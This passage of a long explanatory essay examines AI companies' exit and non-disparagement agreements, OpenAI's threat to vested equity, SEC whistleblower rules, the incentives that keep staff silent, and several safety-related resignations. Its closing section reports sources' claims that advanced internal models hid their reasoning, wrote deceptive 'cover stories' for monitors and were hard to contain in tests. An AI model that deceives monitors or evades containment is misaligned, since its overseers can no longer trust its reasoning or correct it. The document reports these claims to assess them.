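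One commenter in the discussion suggested donors should fund a lawsuit instead of compensating people like Kokotajlo, since one victory would make every former employee less afraid. He thought a court was unlikely to uphold the threat to vested equity. He may have been right, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that it had always granted the units on condition of a release. No court settled the question, and a departing employee with seven days to decide could hardly count on winning.

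### The reversal, and what Altman knew

OpenAI changed its position in stages over six days. Piper asked the company for comment but received none before she published. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources believed, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

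In an apology posted on 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but that its exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling it. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." He invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him. This left it to them to come forward, though some might not have wanted the chief executive to know they were thinking of speaking.

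After Vox published the documents on 22 May, OpenAI went further and said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also said it was releasing former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual terms when they left, so the exception for mutual agreements may well apply to some of those who know most. Outsiders can't easily tell, because anyone still under such a clause may also have promised not to discuss it.

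Several documents are relevant to Altman's claim that he did not know. Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, signed the letter warning employees that they had to sign a release to keep their units. The release has a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. In a leaked message to staff, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

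None of this shows that Altman knew about the clauses, but Vox reports that he signed the Aestas documents of 10 April 2023, which contained the power to cancel units, and that all three signatures on the signature page were his. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge.

Altman's signature is good evidence that he had the chance to know about section 7.5(c), but weaker evidence that he did, because the clause comes about fifty pages into a dense legal agreement and chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have prepared. If he had read the clause, he would have learned that people could lose vested units, which he later said he didn't know, but not that OpenAI was using the threat to stop people criticising it.

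Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, was harsher. In a court declaration that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his role in them. Markov filed the declaration with a brief from twelve former employees in Musk's lawsuit. The accusation is a serious one to make in court, but Markov now works for Anthropic, and an email to Altman about the exit terms from before April 2024 would be much better evidence.

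The documents show that senior management was involved, which rules out the most innocent explanation, that a junior employee inserted the threat alone. If Altman's account is true, OpenAI's most senior executives signed documents that threatened their own staff without noticing the threat. That would be careless rather than dishonest, but it would also mean they had not read the terms that governed most of their employees' wealth.

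### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In the summer of 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that protects investors. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes their 1 July letter asking the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to act quickly.

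SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids any action that impedes a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. It covers private companies as well as listed ones. A company can break it through a contract's wording alone, even if no employee ever tried to contact the SEC.

OpenAI's exit release allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency and to take part in investigations, but they gave up the right to any money if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The SEC pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, partly because they may never work in their industry again. A ban on accepting that money can therefore discourage people from reporting.

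The SEC has treated a similar term as a violation. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a case against Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, whose agreements let former staff help with SEC investigations but made them give up any award. Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 for each of 148 agreements, without admitting the findings.

OpenAI could argue that its wording was narrower than Foot Locker's, which explicitly mentioned an "award". One OpenAI clause concerned claims that an agency brought on the employee's behalf, and another concerned money "from OpenAI". The SEC brings cases for the public and pays awards from its own fund, so a former OpenAI employee might have been free to accept an award. But someone reading the release in the week before the deadline would probably have concluded that they could not receive money for reporting to the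 government.

The complaint also covered agreements other than exit papers. In a letter to Altman dated 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley raised OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Requiring such permission would be a much clearer breach than the lost award, because employees would have to tell the company about a report before making it. The exit release does not require permission to report to agencies, so the strength of that allegation depends on the other contracts.

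The SEC does not seem to have brought a case against OpenAI over the agreements. It may have found no breach, continued an inquiry out of public view, or decided that OpenAI's changes were sufficient. It did give Foot Locker credit for correcting its agreements promptly. Even a successful case might not have cost OpenAI much. At Foot Locker's rate, a company with 500 such agreements would pay $500,000, a trivial sum for a business that investors valued at about $80 billion in 2024.

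The rule also covers only reports about securities law, so an employee can use it to report a belief that OpenAI has misled investors about safety, but not simply a belief that a model is dangerous. It does not protect anyone's right to speak to a newspaper.

### Promises since 2024

Five senators, including Brian Schatz, also wrote to OpenAI in July 2024. Their letter, published by Schatz's office, asked the company to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. It also asked OpenAI to commit to removing other provisions that could be used to punish critics, for example by excluding them from tender offers.

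BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, again except where the agreement was mutual. On the other provisions, OpenAI repeated that it had not cancelled vested equity and would not. That statement did not answer the senators' question about tender offers.

OpenAI had told Vox in May that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. A later sale partly supports this. *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained*, by Negi, cites a Reuters report that more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. Each could sell up to $30 million, and about 75 people reached the limit. OpenAI therefore did not shut out everyone who had left, but these figures don't show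 whether it let its strongest critics sell.

Anthropic admitted to a milder version of the same practice. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had begun removing them on 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. He also said people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this.

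If the equity point is accurate, it is an important difference, because a person who turns down severance pay loses an extra payment rather than years of earnings. But McCandlish's promise not to enforce the old terms was for people who wanted to raise safety concerns, so it did not clearly cover other criticism. His statement came only after another user had publicly alleged that Anthropic had such agreements.

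Much less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Few recent contracts from OpenAI or Anthropic have become public either, so the evidence about their terms in 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of promises the companies made in 2024. California has since restricted contracts that stop some AI employees from reporting catastrophic risks. Ordinary confidentiality duties still apply, and in October 2026 OpenAI cited the mishandling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers.

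A company's control over tender offers matters less once it lists its shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its former staff should in time be able to sell through a broker without asking the company. Former OpenAI employees will depend on OpenAI for a chance to sell until it lists too.

### What confidentiality is good for

AI companies have strong reasons to keep some things secret. A method that makes training much cheaper may have taken a hundred people a year to find, and a competitor could copy it from a two-page description. If every departing researcher could publish such methods, companies would tell their researchers less, including those who work on safety.

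Security is an even better reason for secrecy. An attacker who learns how a company stores its model weights, the files that contain the trained model, has a better chance of stealing them. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could be dangerous to publish even if the company had behaved disgracefully. Employees also see customers' private conversations and colleagues' medical or disciplinary records, and those people have a right to privacy whatever the company has done.

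These reasons justify a non-disclosure agreement that covers particular kinds of information. A commenter in the Kokotajlo discussion had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and thought them perfectly reasonable. Another replied that people who have signed one tend to avoid discussing the company at all, because they can't tell where the legal line is. Both are probably right, and an agreement's effect depends largely on how clearly it is worded. An employee can work out what "model weights" means much more easily than what counts as one of OpenAI's "philosophies".

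A skipped safety test is a harder case. OpenAI's wording made this information confidential, but a competitor would gain almost nothing from learning it. The main harm to the company would be embarrassment and perhaps lost sales. An agreement could let employees disclose that a test was skipped while still protecting test details and results. Even without that exception, it should allow them to tell the board and the relevant regulators.

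None of these reasons supports a non-disparagement clause, because an opinion about the chief executive doesn't help a competitor or a hacker. The best argument for such clauses is that it is unfair for a former employee to hint at terrible things she is "not allowed to discuss" when the company may be unable to answer without revealing its own secrets. Defamation law helps the company only if she states something false. Former employees do make such hints, but companies have press offices and can usually reply in general terms, and hints persuade fewer people than accusations backed by evidence.

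A company and an employee may also settle a personal dispute by agreeing to stop criticising each other. This is fair to both if the company pays new money and the employee has time to take advice. It can still be bad for the public and the company's overseers, who have no say in the deal and lose information that might have mattered to them.

The threat to vested equity is the hardest term to defend. A company needs some remedy when a former employee leaks its secrets, but it can already sue for damages and ask a judge to order the leak stopped, and in both cases it has to prove what the employee did. Under OpenAI's papers, people who had leaked nothing could lose their equity just for refusing to sign.

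## What staff gain and lose by speaking

OpenAI dropped its threat to vested equity in May 2024, which removed one risk of speaking about the company. But an employee who tells a regulator or a reporter about a skipped safety test can still lose her job and pay, and she can't know whether anyone will act on what she says.

### The choice as an inequality

Suppose an engineer knows that her company released a model with half its safety tests undone. Her decision depends on the following:

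- *E* is the vested equity that the company could take away or stop her from selling.
- *p* is the chance that she loses it because she speaks.
- *W* is the future pay she expects to lose, including equity that hasn't vested yet.
- *L* is what she expects to spend on lawyers.
- *q* is the chance that speaking changes something that would not have changed anyway.
- *B* is what the change would be worth to her.
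- *S* is what it would be worth to everyone else.

If she considers only her own interests, she speaks when:

*q* × *B* > (*p* × *E*) + *W* + *L*

For everyone taken together, speaking is worthwhile when *q* × (*B* + *S*) exceeds the same costs. Even this test is slightly too strict, because any equity the company takes from her makes other people's shares worth more.

In an example with invented numbers, the engineer has $2 million of vested equity and thinks she has a 20% chance of losing it if she speaks, an expected loss of $400,000. She also expects to lose $700,000 of future pay and spend $50,000 on lawyers, so speaking would cost her $1.15 million. She thinks speaking has a 10% chance of getting the tests finished. She would pay $600,000 for that, so her expected benefit is $60,000, and she stays silent. If finishing the tests is worth $100 million to everyone else, her silence costs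 them an expected $10 million, nearly nine times what speaking would cost her.

The table changes one term at a time, then combines some of the changes. The reward is $8 million, which she receives only if speaking works, and the job offer fully replaces her lost pay.

| Change | Expected cost to her | Expected benefit to her | Does she speak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,150,000 | $60,000 | No |
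| Contract reform: the company can't touch vested equity | $750,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Cash reward | $1,150,000 | $860,000 | No |
| Job offer elsewhere | $450,000 | $60,000 | No |
| Contract reform and cash reward | $750,000 | $860,000 | Yes |
| Contract reform and job offer | $50,000 | $60,000 | Yes |

On these numbers, no single change is enough. Better odds of success wouldn't be enough either, because even certain success would bring her only $600,000. Someone with little equity and a low salary might need only one of the changes.

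The contract reform does not change *W*, because a dismissed employee's remaining equity normally stops vesting. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI employs most of its staff "at will", so it can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose lucrative future payouts.

Her decision depends on what she believes *p* to be. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but most departing employees signed its exit papers anyway. Its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the reason, may likewise have made other staff more cautious.

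### Why people wait until they have left

An engineer who speaks out suffers nearly all the harm from doing so and gets very little of the benefit. If she prevents a dangerous release, millions of people are safer, but she has no way to charge them for it. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for whistleblower protection partly because employees often see wrongdoing long before the public does but suffer personally for reporting it.

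Staff who fear that advanced AI could kill them along with everyone else have a much larger *B*. But each of them may also think that one person's warning has only a tiny chance of preventing this, which limits how much the larger *B* encourages them to speak.

Leaving the company reduces several of the risks of speaking. A former employee has no job there to lose, has already given up her unvested equity, and may have found other work. Toner made her best-known accusations six months after leaving OpenAI's board.

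Staff who leave also no longer risk losing influence inside the company, a risk the inequality omits. In 2024 Gladstone AI, which wrote a report for the US State Department, spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Many of those who shared concerns thought they would probably lose their say in later decisions if they went public, Gladstone's chief executive said in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*.

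Keeping influence inside the company can be a good reason to stay quiet. A researcher who can persuade her team to delay a release may do more good than one who gives an interview. But the reason is also convenient, because staying quiet protects her salary, and she may overestimate her influence. A fair test would be whether she can name a decision she changed in the past year.

The public loses a lot when staff wait until they have left to speak. By then, the company has usually released the model, and the former employee no longer has access to the records or knows what the company is building next.

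A stock market listing gives staff another reason to wait. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to list within a year. Someone who expects to sell her shares in a few months can avoid most of the risk to those shares by speaking after the sale. If the inequality describes these decisions well, more people are likely to speak once they have sold. But a listing could also lead fewer people to speak, because newly rich employees can afford to leave and may lose interest in the argument.

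### Why each waits for someone else

Suppose reforms have cut the cost of speaking to $50,000, and a single report is certain to bring about a change worth $100,000 to each engineer who knows about the tests. An engineer who is the only one to know will speak, since she gains $50,000 overall. If two engineers know, each would prefer the other to speak, because she would then get the full $100,000 without bearing the cost. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

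Adding witnesses can make it less likely that anyone speaks. If the engineers can't coordinate, each will be torn between speaking and waiting only if both are worth the same to her. Speaking is worth $50,000. Waiting is worth $100,000 if someone else speaks and nothing otherwise, so the two are equal when there is a 50% chance that someone else speaks. With two engineers, each speaks half the time, and there is a 25% chance that neither does. With ten, the chance that the other nine all stay silent must be 50%, so each stays silent about 93% of the time, and the chance that all ten do is about 46%.

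This calculation treats the engineers as identical. In a real group of ten, one may be about to retire or may care far more than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programmes as a way for states to check one another's compliance, but calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.

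A single report is also rarely enough, which gives staff another reason to wait. It is safer to speak second, and the second person is more believable, because the first takes the most risk and has nobody to confirm her story. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten Boeing employees went public after the death of Joshua Dean, who had reported defects at a Boeing supplier. Each had seen hazards, but they hadn't known about one another, so none of them could describe the wider problem.

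Something similar happened after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning in September 2026. "It's what we've all been saying," a colleague wrote in a staff chat, according to The Irish Times, whose reporters spoke to a dozen employees across several companies. Some staff formed groups to press for safeguards, and some urged executives to pause development. Coxon made it easier for his colleagues to tell their managers what they had already agreed on in private, though he probably didn't change many minds inside the companies.

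### Joint letters and anonymity

A joint letter addresses the waiting problem. The organiser can collect signatures in private and publish only when there are enough of them, so nobody has to go first. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed the "Right to Warn" letter that Kokotajlo helped organise in 2024. If a company would fire a lone critic but no more than two signers of a joint letter, each of thirteen signers who still worked there would face a risk of about 15%. A $50,000 legal bill split between them would cost each less than $4,000. The letter would also be more likely to change something than a lone critic would, because a company can't easily blame it on one disgruntled employee.

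However, the letter can include only what every signer will accept. Thirteen people from different teams rarely all have first-hand knowledge of the same incident, such as a skipped test, and each may have a duty to the company to keep what they do know confidential. Joint letters therefore tend to contain general warnings and demands, which are safer to sign but give an investigator less to check. The organisers may also still be easy to single out.

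Staff can instead speak anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, documented more anonymous disclosures in a single year than named ones in nearly a decade. AIWI says the anonymous disclosures had consequences, including a change to one of Meta's internal policies. Anonymity lowers *p* and *W*, but it can also lower *q*, because outsiders can't judge how the source knows what they claim. A company may also identify the source if only a few people saw the leaked document.

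There is little good evidence on the size of *q*. AIWI examined six cases with publicly named whistleblowers and found that some change at the company followed in each. But cases become well known partly because they had results, so an employee whose complaint had no effect is unlikely to appear on such a list.

### What research on fraud shows

Economists know much more about insiders who reveal fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who had exposed each reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago Researcher Finds Whistleblowers Are Best Detectors of Fraud* (2010) gives figures for 216 cases. Employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and the SEC only 6.6%. In a 2007 version of the study, Dyck and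 colleagues put employees at 19%, industry regulators at 16% and the media at 14%.

Employees came first even though they had some of the weakest incentives. The economists quoted in *paradox of whistle blowing* (hicksian, 2008) called this "a paradox of whistle blowing" and explained that employees have better access to information. This explanation fits AI companies well, since outsiders can see so little of their safety testing.

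The percentages don't show how often an employee who knows of a fraud reports it. The study could only include frauds that somebody exposed, and employees presumably stay silent more often about the others.

The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, generally between 15% and 30%. Dyck and colleagues found that these rewards affected whether people exposed fraud and did not increase frivolous lawsuits, the usual objection to them.

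Rewards may also prevent fraud. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes how a researcher named Lee studied state versions of the law. She examined companies in which state pension funds held shares, because an insider who exposed fraud at one of these companies could claim a reward. Audit fees fell by about 5% once a company became subject to such a law, perhaps because auditors saw less risk of fraud. The evidence is indirect because auditors set fees for many reasons.

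The SEC's experience suggests that most people seeking a reward still go to their own company first, which eases the worry that they will bypass it and let a fixable problem grow. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites the agency's 2021 report to Congress, in which about three-quarters of the people who received awards had first raised the matter internally. People who reported and received nothing may have behaved differently.

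*How Costly is Whistleblowing?* uses court records, background checks and profiles from a professional networking site to trace the careers of whistleblowers after they brought cases under the False Claims Act. Ordinary employees suffered substantial financial losses, but middle and senior managers did not appear to. A whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000.

In *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Aaron Kesselheim and his co-authors asked people who had exposed major fraud by drug companies about their motives and experiences. Many felt that their payment was too small for what they had sacrificed, according to Bankhead (2010). Investigations of retaliation can also take years. Wilson and colleagues report that US officials needed nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower.

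### How far this carries over to AI staff

AI researchers are scarce, and competitors want to hire them. In this respect they resemble the managers in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, who seem to have recovered, more than the ordinary employees in that paper. Todor Markov, who in a court declaration accused Altman of lying, now works for Anthropic. However, only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so if three or four of them refuse to hire a researcher, she loses most of the jobs she trained for. A competitor may also welcome criticism of OpenAI but wonder whether the critic will one day criticise it too.

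The fraud research is a poorer guide for AI company staff because they hold equity. AIWI's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI's stock-based pay reached $4.4 billion in 2024, more than the company's revenue. An expected reward of $140,000 would cover only 7% of the vested equity in the example above.

Whistleblower rewards depend on a breach of the law, because they are a share of what the wrongdoer has to pay. If an AI company does something dangerous but legal, there is no penalty to share. Congress could authorize a fixed sum instead, but an official would then have to decide which warnings about lawful dangers deserve it, which is much harder than calculating a percentage of a fine.

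### What surveys of AI staff show

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity or vesting.

The 82% figure is weak evidence about safety. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the figure would include someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the percentages mean little unless we know how many people responded and how the agency found them. The two reasons are more interesting because they closely match *W* and *E*.

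For comparison, Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) found that 33% of American workers fear negative consequences if they report misconduct. The law firm's survey had more than 1,000 respondents. It measured fear rather than past silence, so the gap between 33% and 82% doesn't show that AI companies are worse than other employers.

A large share of the current and former staff and contractors AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. One former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on it. A respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality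 agreement. That belief may well have been wrong, since even OpenAI's exit papers allowed reports to government agencies.

AIWI gives no percentages for these findings, and it campaigns for stronger protections. The survey quotations in Wilson and colleagues' paper come from the same organisation under its earlier name, so they don't independently support the findings. AIWI has since designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. The survey includes questions that only an insider could answer, to screen out impostors. People with a grievance will still be more likely to take part, and respondents don't have to name their employer, which could make it difficult to compare companies.

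### Whether motives discredit a claim

Some people benefit from speaking even if it changes nothing. A researcher with a strong conscience may feel better for having spoken. Others gain a reputation for courage, a book contract or a better job at a competitor.

These incentives can also affect what people say. An author has reason to make events dramatic and to save the best ones for the book. A campaigner may leave out facts that complicate the message, while someone who works for a competitor may notice only her old employer's faults. The law can also influence what they say. Wilson and colleagues point out that AI staff have had to present safety concerns as securities violations to gain protection, so a researcher worried about a dangerous model may accuse the company of deceiving its investors.

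Critics of whistleblowers argue that having something to gain discredits a speaker's claim. This is partly right when the speaker's word is the only evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company skipped a test. An insider with nothing to gain might claim it did 80% of the time if that is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Her claim should raise the reader's estimate to about 77%. A competitor's employee might make the same claim 90% of the time if it is true and 60% if it is false, so hearing it from her should raise the estimate only to about 39%.

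But her motive can't change whether the company ran the test. If she supplies the test log and the company's own systems confirm that it is genuine, it proves the same thing as it would if anyone else had supplied it. Her motive therefore affects how much checking her claim needs, but largely stops mattering once an investigator has checked the claim properly. The investigator should still ask which documents she left out. If Murati's screenshots had come from Altman's fiercest enemy, the sensible next step would still have been to speak to Kwon.

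Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his equity is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have misread OpenAI's plans.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former staff of AI companies, several of whom warned of human extinction. Some people suspect that such warnings are marketing, because they make the companies' products sound powerful. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Many people who defend an AI company also have a motive, because they own shares in it.

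## Public warnings on resignation, and how they differ from reports of wrongdoing

Researchers who leave an AI company over safety often explain themselves in a few posts or a short letter. These statements usually mix several kinds of claim, and the researcher can be right about some but not others. Readers tend to accept or dismiss the whole statement, depending on what they already think of the company.

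### A test for a resignation statement

It helps to take the statement a sentence at a time and ask three questions:

- **Does it name a fact that somebody could check?** "We tested the model for six days" is either true or false, and an investigator with the company's records could find out which.
- **Does it name a promise that the company broke?** If so, there should be a text with a date, and a reader should be able to say what would have counted as keeping the promise.
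- **Is it only a judgement about risk?** No record could settle whether a company "isn't taking this seriously enough". The useful questions are what the speaker was in a position to see, and whether colleagues who saw the same things agree.

A report of wrongdoing needs at least one checkable fact, and usually a broken law or promise as well. A warning can consist entirely of judgement and still be more important. For example, a correct judgement that a technology is about to become uncontrollable matters more than proof that a company failed to file a form.

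### Jan Leike and the 20% promise

*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Jan Leike's judgement that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also made the factual claim that his Superalignment team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", meaning time on the chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI had made a promise about that compute.

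When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI much smarter than people. It called the team its main research bet on the problem but said it expected many teams to contribute.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never got close to 20%. It received much less in quarterly budgets, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. The sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or equity. William Saunders (2024) later gave a similar account under his own name in written testimony to the Senate, saying that the team's leaders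 and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Leike's claim about compute therefore holds up well. It's harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source gave three possible readings, and The New Yorker's figure looks very different under each:

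| Reading of the promise | Share due in the first year | What 1% to 2% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | A tenth of the promised amount, at most |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5% | Between a fifth and two-fifths of it |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1% to 2% | On schedule |

The table assumes that The New Yorker measured the team's share against the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the magazine used a later, larger total, the team received somewhat more compute than the table shows.

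The third reading is implausible. OpenAI had said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, which was a reason not to put off most of the work for three years, and it closed the team after ten months. The phrase about many teams gives OpenAI a better defence. In its reply to five senators in the summer of 2024, it said that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company. BNN Bloomberg reports that it also said it would continue to uphold the 20% promise, now described as covering safety-related research in general. That is broader than the original wording, which concerned superintelligence. OpenAI would be changing the promise if it counted routine safety tests of ChatGPT towards the total.

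On an ordinary reading of its commitment, OpenAI probably fell short while the team existed. The four-year period formally runs until July 2027, and the company could settle the question by publishing how much it has spent and on what.

Five of the sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after the failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, but one said it had been there from the start. If that person is right, the shortage can't have begun as a punishment for Sutskever's vote.

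Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike, thanking him and saying that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted to put more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about future ones. They and Leike disagreed about how to make AI safe, which fits his statement that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities.

### Closed teams and missing staff

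Rosie Campbell's account, given under oath, is the easiest to check. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that at the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve both her AGI Readiness team and the Superalignment team. OpenAI did close both, but it had disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, so either Campbell or the reporter conflated two events. The AGI Readiness team broke up around the time that Miles Brundage, its senior adviser, resigned in October 2024.

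Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI offered the members other jobs, and Campbell left because she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted. To show that OpenAI had cut back on safety, someone would need to count the people working on it before and after the team closed.

Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, only about 16 were left by August 2024. This is a good kind of claim for a former employee to make because OpenAI could check it against a staff list, though the result would depend on who counted as working on safety. OpenAI had just reassigned about 25 people from Superalignment, and some may have continued similar research under another manager. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he presumably heard about later departures from former colleagues.

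When The New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply is embarrassing, but a confused press officer's remark is poor evidence of what OpenAI's several thousand employees work on.

### Two departures in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was for himself and the organisation to let values govern actions. He named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so there was no specific allegation to confirm or deny. Some readers treated the letter as an exposé, which seems unfair to Sharma and Anthropic.

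Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in the same week and gave her reasons in an essay for The New York Times. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just begun to test. The tests were public, so she revealed no secret. She argued that people tell a chatbot very private things, and that advertising revenue would give OpenAI a growing reason to exploit them. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's published rules but doubted that later ones would.

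Hitzig's warning is a forecast about a promise that OpenAI had not yet broken. It is more useful than most forecasts because anyone can check it by comparing OpenAI's later advertising rules with those at launch.

### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Writing on X about Anthropic and OpenAI, he said "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

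The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, and Mint later reported more than 100 million. The Associated Press wrote that it had reached 100 million people, which is probably a mistake, since one person can view several posts in a thread and view each more than once.

Coxon worked at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026, so he had been at Anthropic for about two months, not the three years that press reports often gave. He criticised the two companies equally, but he had seen far more of OpenAI.

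Nearly everything in the thread is judgement. Coxon also told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". That warning has a date, but the word "could" makes it very hard to prove wrong.

Coxon did make one factual claim, that people building AI believe it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making models do what people intend) at Anthropic, said Coxon was "correct", according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at more than 10%, but stressed that present models pose relatively little risk. Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers do believe this could happen in the next few years, and that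 more senior people tend to worry more.

So at least some senior people hold roughly the belief Coxon described, although Hubinger's ten-year period is much longer than Coxon's. Replies from two colleagues who chose to respond don't show how common the belief is. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity", but lawyers include almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't complain later.

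None of this shows that the belief is true. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they are better placed than a pretraining researcher to judge it. But many people take safety jobs because they are already worried, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

Neither company replied to Coxon directly, according to Mint. Coxon had alleged no particular misconduct, so they had little to deny. Altman told staff that week that OpenAI might consider slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with competitors, and Anthropic published a report on criminals and governments misusing its models. Four days after the thread, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that also called for a slower pace.

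### The November 2026 Axios report

Many staff with similar worries have stayed in their jobs. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. She describes them as familiar with the companies' internal debates, but some were outside the companies, so the number of worried employees among them is smaller than the total.

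The sources told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources also feared that executives, whom they may seldom meet, would choose profits over safety.

The report contains more checkable claims than Coxon's thread. Researchers have tried to supervise models by having them write out their reasoning before they answer. Mills's sources said that some of the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or had written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. An outside evaluator with access to the test logs could confirm or refute all of this, but a newspaper reader can't because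 Mills names no model, test or date.

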